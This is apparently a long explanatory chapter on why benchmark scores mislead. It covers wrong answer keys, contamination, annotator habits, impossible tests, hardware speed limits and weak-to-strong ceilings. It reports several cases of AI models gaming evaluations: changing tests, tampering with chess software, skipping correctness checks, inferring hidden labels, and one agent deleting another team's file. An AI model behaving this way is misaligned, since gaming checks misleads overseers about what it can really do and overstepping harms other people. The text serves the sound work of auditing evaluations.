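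When a machine translation is scored by its similarity to a reference translation, the human baseline is sometimes a second person's translation scored the same way. A machine can beat this baseline just by resembling the reference more than the second person's translation does. That is easy if it learned from similar translations, because translators tend to follow the wording and sentence order of the source text. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, had people rewrite reference translations in freer language. Similarity to the rewritten references matched human judgements of quality better than similarity to the original references, even though the scores were much lower.

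## Finding gains that come from the metric or the test set

An audit of the answer key produces a list of items on which the key is wrong. Researchers can use this list to correct the score, and the model's answers to those items can also show where a high score came from.

Suppose the test with 60 wrong keys among 1,000 questions has four options per question. A model tries to answer correctly and errs 5% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. It will choose any particular wrong option 1.7% of the time, so it should match about one of the 60 wrong keys. If it matches 20, luck is not a serious explanation, because the chance of that many matches is less than one in a billion billion.

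We can use the model's answers to the other 40 questions to check whether its 20 matches arose only because questions with wrong keys are harder than the rest. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, it would have to get all 60 questions wrong before we should expect 20 matches. Suppose it instead gets 35 of the other 40 right and gives some other wrong answer on five. Then 20 of its 25 errors match the key, when we would expect about eight from an even spread, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the matches.

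### Four causes of shared errors

The model may have memorised the key. It may have picked up a common human misconception that the key's author also held. A related model may have written the key. Or the audit may be wrong, in which case the key and the model were right all along. Three further tests help to tell these apart:

| Cause | Model on the same question, reworded | Model on a new question about the same point | Unrelated models on the original question |
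|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised key | Often switches to the right answer | Usually right | Usually right, unless they have also seen the test |
| Common misconception | Repeats the error | Repeats the error | Often make the same error |
| Key written by a related model | Repeats the error | Repeats the error | Usually right |
| Mistaken audit | Keeps its answer, which is right | Usually right | Usually agree with the key |

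A good rewording shuffles the options or changes a number so that the right answer changes. A model that still gives the old answer has probably memorized it. The auditor should also reword some questions whose answer keys are correct, because a clumsy rewording can make any model change its answer.

These tests can't distinguish a misconception from a mistaken audit. In both cases the models' answers match each other and the key, and the auditor's answer differs. Telling them apart requires new evidence, such as a calculation or a primary source.

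Suppose rewording the questions changes 15 of the model's 20 shared errors but only one in 20 of its answers to the control questions. Memorisation then explains about 14 of the shared errors, or 1.4 points of the score. But a model that has memorised 14 of 60 wrong keys has probably memorised right ones at a similar rate, about 220 of the other 940. It would have answered 95% of those correctly anyway, so memorisation adds about 11 more marks. In total, memorisation raises the score by about 2.5 points, nearly half of which the audit of wrong keys could not detect directly.

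### Changing one part of the test at a time

A score can rise because the model has memorised test answers, which is a form of contamination. It can also rise because of an artefact of the metric, or because the model has learned the habits of the people who wrote or graded the test.

Scoring the same answers in a different way tests for a metric artefact. Writing new questions and keeping the same scoring tests for contamination. Having different people write the questions or grade the answers tests for learned habits. If only one of these changes removes the lead, that is good evidence of the cause.

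New questions may also be harder, as the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 may have been. One check is to give both tests to a few models trained before the original came out. If their scores fall as much as the new model's, difficulty probably explains the drop.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it. It has to write its own fix, which counts only if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI compiled the benchmark in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark to filter out faulty ones.

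OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark, one of which is that many of its tests were still faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

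The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and it is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added a parameter of that name around that time. Skill alone is unlikely to pass a test with an unstated requirement, just as it is unlikely to match a wrong answer key.

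OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's identification number alone.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't establish how many. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, although another model checked for this. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. That would be hard to work out, because the faulty tests lowered scores while contamination raised them.

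OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

A model with access to tools can also find the answers during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls this "solution contamination", meaning that an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

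The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, but they now looked for answers in the test's own systems instead of searching the web. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up solutions online, but the model can still use answers it learned in training.

### Learning the habits of annotators

In the late 2010s, test designers often hired a small group of online workers to write thousands of questions, then split them at random into training and test sets. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant investigated whether models were learning the writers' habits along with the task. They trained BERT, then a leading language model, on three such datasets.

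Researchers first added the identity of each question's writer to BERT's input. This should be irrelevant to the answer, but accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. It also rose on the other two datasets, though one of those rises could have been chance. Even without the added input, BERT could often identify prolific writers from their text.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions from writers who had contributed nothing to the training set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split for all five groups of writers they tried. The 23-point drop is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only about 44 questions, but large drops in all five groups are hard to attribute to chance. On the other datasets, accuracy fell in about half the cases.

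Another explanation is that the new writers wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training set. If the questions were just hard, a few examples should barely help. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so BERT had scored lower mainly because it hadn't been trained on that writer's questions. On MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 writers, accuracy hardly changed.

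Their remedy is to have different people write the training and test questions. This also makes comparisons with people fairer, since the people in a human baseline usually haven't seen hundreds of questions by the same writer.

Models can also learn the noise in annotators' labels. In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation*, Foley tried to estimate when a score becomes suspicious, using 343 web pages that people had rated for controversy. Foley simulated a human rater by picking one of each page's existing labels at random, and compared it with another label picked the same way. The simulated rater typically had an AUC (the chance that a controversial page gets a higher rating than an uncontroversial one) of 0.852, and the best published program had 0.856. Foley concluded that nobody should believe a higher score on this dataset without more labels.

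That is too strict, for the same reason that agreement between annotators isn't a ceiling. The simulated rater scored 0.890 when Foley used the average label as the key. A score above the simulated rater's is still a good reason to collect labels from new people. If the program still leads on the new labels, noise in the old labels didn't cause its lead.

### Tests that nobody can pass without cheating

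Metric artefacts are easiest to see when a model that follows the instructions must score zero. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) set up this situation in two coding benchmarks by having a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task descriptions. For example, if the description asks for a function that adds numbers, a test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, so every pass violates them.

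In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, the wrong test is added alongside the original, so a program has to satisfy two contradictory requirements. For the tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers also checked that the original human fix failed, and removed any task where it didn't.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are shorter and self-contained, it passed only 2.9%. Models passed either by changing the tests or by writing code that produced the expected results without following the description.

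GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with loose instructions and 1% with strict instructions to stop and report any faulty tests. The loosest instructions were to follow the description and also pass all the tests, so some of those passes may reflect contradictory orders more than a tendency to cheat. Either way, a pass was not evidence of programming skill.

These rates do not carry over directly to ordinary benchmarks. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, and when Zhong and colleagues hid theirs, successful cheating fell almost to zero. When a model can see the tests, we can roughly correct its score using its pass rate on impossible tasks. Suppose a model passes 80% of ordinary tasks and 20% of impossible ones. If it cheats only on tasks that it can't solve, and succeeds in cheating on 20% of those, then it solves 75% of the ordinary tasks and passes the other 5% by cheating.

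A game against an unbeatable opponent is similar. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told o3 to beat Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. o3 won no games fairly, but it tampered with the game's software in 88% of its runs.

### Programs that run faster than the hardware allows

When the score is a running time, physics limits how low it can go. AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and a kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. In February 2025, Sakana AI said its AI system had written kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

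Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana AI then admitted its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user had noticed this by examining some of the kernels.

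*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Sakana AI, shows how much such flaws can matter. A kernel-writing system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, but the average fell to 1.49 times when the researchers left out the faulty tasks. The two averages cover different tasks, so cheating may not account for the whole difference. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times.

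*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of a faulty KernelBench task. The kernel has to turn a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, then return the average share. For a list of 1,000 numbers, that average is always 0.001. A kernel that returns 0.001 without reading its input therefore passes every test and runs extremely fast.

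A short calculation can expose many false speed-ups. A GPU can perform only so many operations per second and move only so much data, so

shortest possible time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works this out for multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an Nvidia H100. The task takes about 137 billion operations and the chip can do about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so the minimum time is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. If PyTorch needs 0.2 milliseconds, no kernel can be more than about 1.45 times faster, and we can reject a claimed tenfold speedup without reading the code.

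A large speed-up over PyTorch isn't suspicious in itself, because the limit applies to the task and not to PyTorch's method. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) found almost no relationship between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and how close it came to the hardware's limit. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time.

Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation. Their method accounts for the size of the tables but not the numbers in them, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts. One of Sakana AI's largest claims, a 57-fold speed-up for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, might have been genuine for this reason. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along one diagonal line, so a kernel that skips the zeros does far less arithmetic.

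The limit also depends on numerical precision, because GPUs calculate faster with less precise numbers. A kernel can beat the limit by using lower precision than the limit was calculated for, and whether that is cheating depends on how precise the results need to be. Timing errors can also cause small violations, so *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) flags only runs more than 10% faster than the limit.

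A kernel that cheats, for example by skipping half of a slow calculation, can still stay within the limit. Lin and colleagues therefore combine the limit with other checks, such as testing each kernel on several sets of random inputs and having a language model read the code. They flagged 14.5% of the submissions from their own AI agents as attempts to game the evaluation.

### How often current models cheat

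Cheating rates now vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan publishes its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

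Small differences between these rates mean little, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. The rates also don't measure how far cheating inflates a benchmark score, because Gray Swan counts other kinds of misconduct too. For example, Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. The tracker is more useful for deciding which models' high scores need the closest inspection.

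Inspection usually means reading the record of what the model did, and in large evaluations another language model does the reading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes such a monitor and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. Zhong and colleagues could measure how much these monitors miss, because every pass on their impossible tasks was a known violation. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor with the SWE-bench detection rates correctly flags 10% of runs, the model cheated in about 15% to 24% of all runs.

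## When the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels

In weak-to-strong experiments, a student that learns from a weak teacher's labels usually scores below the supervised ceiling, which is the score of the same model trained on correct labels. But several studies have reported students that score above it. Chance, wrong labels and selection can produce this result, as with other ceilings, and so can a few causes specific to this kind of experiment.

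### How the experiments work

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. Burns and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a model does work that people can't judge, such as writing a million lines of complicated code. They couldn't test this directly in 2023, so they put a small language model in the place of the human judge. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels, then have it label new examples. It makes many mistakes.
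2. Train a much larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

All three models then take the same test, which has correct labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student on a scale from the teacher's score, at 0, to the ceiling, at 1:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 66% and the ceiling model 70%, PGR is 0.6.

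Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students almost always beat their teachers. On the language tasks, the largest student had a median PGR of about 0.25 with the weakest teacher. When the training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's, the median rose to nearly 0.8. On the preference task, PGR was usually about 0.1.

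A student can beat its teacher because a large model has already learned most of what it needs from ordinary text, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Some of the teacher's mistakes also seem hard to copy. Larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller ones did, even though training pushed both to imitate the teacher.

These results may overstate how well people could teach a more capable model. Such a model would have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so it might copy human mistakes more easily than a large model copies a small one's. The student models had also probably been trained on good human answers to similar tasks before the experiment.

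### Why PGR exaggerates small leads

Suppose the ceiling is 70% and the student scores 71%. With a teacher at 60%, PGR is 11/10, or 1.1. With a teacher at 68%, it is 3/2, or 1.5. The student is one point above the ceiling in both cases, but the second PGR looks much more impressive.

Subtracting 1 from PGR shows why:

PGR − 1 = (student − ceiling) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The excess over 1 is the student's lead divided by the gap between the ceiling and the teacher. When that gap is small, PGR magnifies the student's lead, along with any error in measuring the ceiling. Here is the same student, at 71%, with different results for the ceiling run:

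| Ceiling | PGR with a teacher at 60% | PGR with a teacher at 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 69% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 67% | 1.6 | −3.0 |

In the bottom right cell, the ceiling run did worse than the teacher, so PGR makes no sense there. A student that beat both gets −3, while a student at 66%, worse than both, would get +2.

Le and colleagues reported a PGR of 1537.5%, which means that the student's gain over its teacher was about 15 times the ceiling model's gain over the same teacher. If the student gained six points, for example, the ceiling model gained only about 0.4. A PGR this large mostly reflects how close the teacher already was to the ceiling.

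EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, found no gap to recover on four of its 25 datasets because the teacher, the student and the ceiling model all had an AUC above 0.999. The group left those datasets out of its other results.

A student's PGR can also include ability it had before any training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, avoid this by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's. In one of their experiments, the teacher answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly, the untrained student 73.8% and the ceiling model 81.2%. Training on a random selection of the teacher's labels brought the student to 74.7%. This gave it a PGR of 0.83, but its PGR would have been 0.81 without any training. Measured from the untrained student's score, it recovered only 12% of the gap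 to the ceiling.

Anyone who reports a PGR should therefore also give the scores used to calculate it, including the untrained student's, and state how many points the trained student scored above the ceiling.

### Six causes and how to test them

If a student's lead over the ceiling is large enough to need an explanation, each possible cause has its own control experiment:

| Possible cause | Control experiment |
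|---|---|
| An unlucky ceiling run | Train the ceiling model several times with different random seeds |
| A badly tuned or overfitted ceiling model | Tune it as thoroughly as the student, using a separate validation set |
| Errors in the "correct" labels | Audit the labels, then retrain and rescore both models |
| Filtered or additional data for the student | Train the ceiling model on correct labels for exactly the student's examples |
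| Knowledge that only the teacher had | Check whether the student beats a second ceiling run mainly on questions that the teacher got right |
| Selection on the test set | Score the chosen student once on new questions |

Researchers may spend weeks tuning a new method but run the ceiling only once, with standard settings. The ceiling then falls short of what the model could do with correct labels. Burns and colleagues avoided this in one experiment. They found that the student did better on the preference task if it was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels. This training also helped the ceiling model, so they retrained the ceiling with it before comparing the two. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, though the gain would have looked larger against the old ceiling.

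Errors in the "correct" labels can distort the comparison in either direction. Errors in the training labels tend to lower the ceiling model's score, but if the test labels contain the same kinds of error, that model can score higher by repeating them. Correcting the labels can therefore either widen the student's lead or remove it.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's labels is right. The student then learns only from the labels with the highest predicted chance of being right. The ceiling model gets the same number of correct labels, so the student's lead can't come from having more data, but it could come from having better examples. The researchers suggest that their filter favours easy questions, which may help early in training, and that it often keeps the better answer when the official label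 is not the best one.

The filter learned to recognise correct labels by training on a different dataset, for which the researchers had the correct answers. The student therefore benefited indirectly from correct labels that the ceiling model never saw.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared the student with the ceiling model in eight general-knowledge settings. The student scored higher in three, but a paired test found only one of those leads statistically significant. The ceiling model was significantly better in two. On mathematics problems, the student scored 0.8 to 1.0 points below the ceiling in all four comparisons. Filtering clearly brought students close to the ceiling, but there is much less evidence that it took them past it.

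A small teacher model trained on a task can correctly answer questions that a large model gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. On average, the teachers scored 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, a PGR of about 0.46. The students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher had got right and the ceiling model had got wrong.

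Goel and colleagues conclude that the students must have learned those answers from the teacher. That is probably true of some of them, but two training runs of the same model on the same correct labels would also miss different questions, so a student could get some of these right through the same random variation. A second ceiling run would show how many answers this variation explains.

Goel and colleagues estimate that a student would score 89.2%, about three points above the usual ceiling, if it could combine everything that its teacher and the ceiling model had learned. A student can pass the usual ceiling if it gains more from what the teacher has learned than it loses to the teacher's mistakes. The average student in this study did not, and it correctly answered only 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the teacher got wrong. Students gained most on tasks where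 their errors differed from the teacher's.

A student often improves early in training and then gets worse as it learns the teacher's mistakes, so its score depends on when training stops. Burns and colleagues measured how much it helps to choose that moment using the test labels. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than choosing with the teacher's labels. They call using the test labels this way "cheating" and did it only to measure the effect. EleutherAI chose when to stop using a separate validation set labelled by the teacher, which is fair because it requires no correct labels.

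Repeated testing has a weaker version of the same effect. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against correct labels many times during development. To limit this effect, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### A student above the ceiling in mathematics

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, reported PGRs of 1.21, 1.21 and 1.27 in three of their four main tests. Their method has two stages. The teacher first answers each training question ten times, and the student learns only from questions on which enough of the answers agree. The trained student then answers the questions this filter removed. The researchers add its most consistent answers to the training set and train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set.

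Each stage has a threshold for how much agreement is enough, and Shi and colleagues tried many combinations. Their main results come from the combination with the highest test score. The averages below cover all the combinations for the second stage that they list:

| Strong model and test | Teacher | Ceiling | Average student | Best student | PGR of the average | PGR of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
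| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 1.04 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 31.9% | 35.2% | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 71.4% | 72.9% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 19.7% | 21.8% | 1.01 | 1.27 |

(GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.)

The average student scores about the same as the ceiling in two tests and below it in the other two. This comparison is a little unfair to the students, because the average includes some obviously poor thresholds that a sensible researcher might have avoided. But most of the excess over the ceiling comes from choosing the best of 13 to 16 combinations by their test scores, which favors the students.

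The leads are also small. The best students beat their ceilings by 1.1, 2.0 and 2.2 points, or 15 of 1,319 questions on GSM8K and 10 and 11 of 500 on MATH. If we treat each pair of scores as independent, the standard errors of these leads are about 1.5, 3.0 and 2.6 points, so every lead is smaller than its standard error. A paired comparison might be more precise.

Shi and colleagues checked whether 500 questions were enough by retesting 13 versions of the DeepSeek student on the full set of 5,000 MATH questions, which includes the original 500. Seven of the 13 had beaten the ceiling on the small set, but only three did on the large one. The best student's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8, and its PGR fell from 1.27 to 1.07.

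They attribute the lower PGRs to the teacher's score, which was two points lower on the larger test, but that explains only part of the drop. If the student had kept its 2.2-point lead over the ceiling, the wider gap between teacher and ceiling would have lowered PGR only to 1.20. The rest of the drop came from the shrinking lead, as we should expect after picking the best of several scores on a short test.

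The student's training questions came from the same set as the ceiling model's, so extra questions are unlikely to explain its lead. Most other causes remain possible. Each combination of model and test has only one ceiling score, so we can't tell how much that score would vary between runs. The filter also selected the student's questions, and no ceiling model learned from correct answers to the same selection, so the selection itself could explain the lead.

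The teachers may also have had knowledge that the strong models lacked. Both teachers were chat models, already trained to follow instructions and explain their answers, and the strong models had not had this training. The students learned from step-by-step solutions written by these chat models and later by the students themselves, while the ceiling model's solutions presumably came from the datasets.

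The form of the solutions strongly affects scores in these tests. When Shi and colleagues removed the reasoning and trained on final answers alone, the GSM8K ceiling fell from 80.4% to 30.9%. A difference in writing style could easily change the score by a point or two. To test this, they could train the ceiling model on solutions written by a chat model that reached the correct answer.

They also tried the method on SciQ, a set of science questions, with a single fixed threshold. The students' PGRs were 0.66 and 0.61, which is what we would expect if the search over thresholds had produced the earlier excess. This doesn't prove that it did, because SciQ is a different kind of task.

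The method seems to work. On GSM8K, a Llama student trained on all of the teacher's answers scored 75.2%, and the average second-stage student scored more than five points higher. So there is good evidence that the method brings students close to the ceiling, but not that they pass it.

### A model that labelled its own training data

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses no teacher. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a model label its own training data. The method starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds others one at a time, aiming for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum "true". Without this penalty, the model could make every label easy to predict by giving all the examples the same one.

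The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels:

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

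On the first three tasks, the model came within about a point of its ceiling but never passed it. On a fourth task, judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for a copy trained on human labels. Each of those labels came from a single annotator, while the test used the majority vote of four people. The copy had therefore learned from noisier labels than those used in the test, so its score was not a ceiling in the same sense.

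The blog task is the most striking because people are bad at it. Five annotators reached about 60% accuracy on 100 pairs of posts, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error of the human score is about five points, so chance can't explain the model's lead of nearly 20 points. The correct labels came from the bloggers' own reports about themselves, so the model couldn't have raised its score by copying the annotators' mistakes. If we treat the annotators as the weak teacher, PGR is about 0.96.

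Wen and colleagues write that they were at first "very skeptical" of their results, which were suspiciously close to those from training on the real labels. The obvious explanation was that the real labels had leaked into training. They repeated the experiment several times on different datasets. They also copied the data without labels into a new file and ran the method on that. One of the researchers then reproduced the findings independently, with different code and a different model.

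The researchers also checked whether the tests were so forgiving that any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well. They made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as the model's but had randomly scattered errors, and the model did substantially worse with these. A label set's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how well a model learns from it.

They had a harder time ruling out contamination because they couldn't search the training data of Llama, the model family behind most of the results. They take the untrained models' near-chance scores on several of the tests as a sign that the models had not memorised the answers. This is weak evidence, because an untrained model may do badly just because it can't interpret the question. The same models did well after training, so their first scores clearly didn't reflect everything they had already learned. The researchers' other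 arguments are better. They had turned two of the benchmarks into a different kind of question, and the method also worked on company data that was not used in the model's initial training.

Wen and colleagues tested where the method fails by pretending to like only poems that mention the sun. They told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because its concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The method can bring out a concept the model already has, but it can't discover what a particular person wants.

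A model may also pick up on the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets are too easy for methods like this, because truth is the most noticeable difference between the examples. In one experiment, they took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Several methods then became much worse at finding the right solution.

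Canavan and colleagues also tried unbalanced data, in which nearly all the examples were correct, and questions with no factual answer. None of the methods they tested worked reliably under all these conditions. They did not test Internal Coherence Maximization itself, but they tested a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also used the method at a larger scale, to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained a reward model, which scores answers, without human labels, and then trained the assistant to get high scores from it. On average, the assistant did as well as one whose reward model was trained on human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. Another reward model did the grading, so this result depends on how accurate its scores are. When the researchers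 tested the two reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average, so the good result without labels in the smaller experiments didn't fully carry over.

### Automated researchers with a PGR of 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had nearly closed the gap between a weak teacher and the ceiling. The researchers asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better weak-to-strong methods. Each agent could run experiments, share findings with the others and send its student's answers to a server, which returned a PGR. The teacher and the student were small open models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both predicted which chatbot answer people prefer.

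According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days.

Those figures make the human baseline look stronger than it was. The two people spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and worked a combined 800 hours. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used a human baseline of 28 people, each with at least a year of experience in AI safety and a paper on the problem they worked on. Its authors still warn that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

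Selection may have inflated the 0.97, because the agents could submit as many answers as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set.

Some of the agents also gamed the evaluation, in ways that the researchers had not predicted:

- They found patterns in the data that gave away the answer, so that the student could ignore both the teacher and the question. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually right.
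- They trained many copies with different random seeds, kept the luckiest and built on it.
- They worked out some of the hidden test labels from the way their scores changed between submissions.
- On a coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, although the student was supposed to judge it by reading.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers also considered limiting submissions, but this stopped the gaming only when the limit was extremely low, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still gamed the test.

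Each task had a second test set with different or harder questions, which should expose tricks that work only on the original data. But on mathematics and coding, some tricks worked on the second set too. A new test set is a poor check if it has the same giveaway patterns as the old one.

A better check is to try the method on a different task. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' best chat methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was about twice the PGR of the best human-tuned method. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding, because it relied on the answers the student gave before training, which were much poorer for code.

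These results show that the agents found at least one method that works beyond the data they used to develop it. They also suggest how misleading a single PGR can be, since the same method scored 0.97 on one task and 0.47 on another.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the best method may not have been tried on Sonnet 4. The researchers also suspect that their way of getting the large model's assessment of each answer was too simple. The method uses those assessments to correct the teacher's labels, and in this trial they were too weak to correct many.

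## Showing that a model is better than the people it was compared with

A model that learns only from people's answers can be right more often than any of those people. So an auditor who has ruled out luck, wrong labels and leaked answers doesn't have to assume there is another fault. Explaining how a model can outperform the people it learned from is fairly easy. Showing that a particular model has done so is harder, and the best evidence doesn't depend on the labels.

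### How a model can be better than its labellers

Suppose three people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of the questions and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so their majority vote is right on 89.6%.

A model trained on these people's labels can get the same benefit without a vote if it always gives the more likely answer, as the classifier in Richie and colleagues' simulations did. This can work even with one labeller, because the model can use the labels on similar questions to correct a mistake on one.

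Averaging doesn't remove mistakes people share. Suppose the three people still get 80% right each, but they all believe a myth that makes them wrong on the same 10% of questions. If their other errors are independent, their majority vote is now right on 86.9%. Asking more people who believe the myth would bring this closer to 90% but never above it. A model trained on their labels will learn the myth too, because every label on those questions supports it.

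### Formulas that beat the clinicians they imitated

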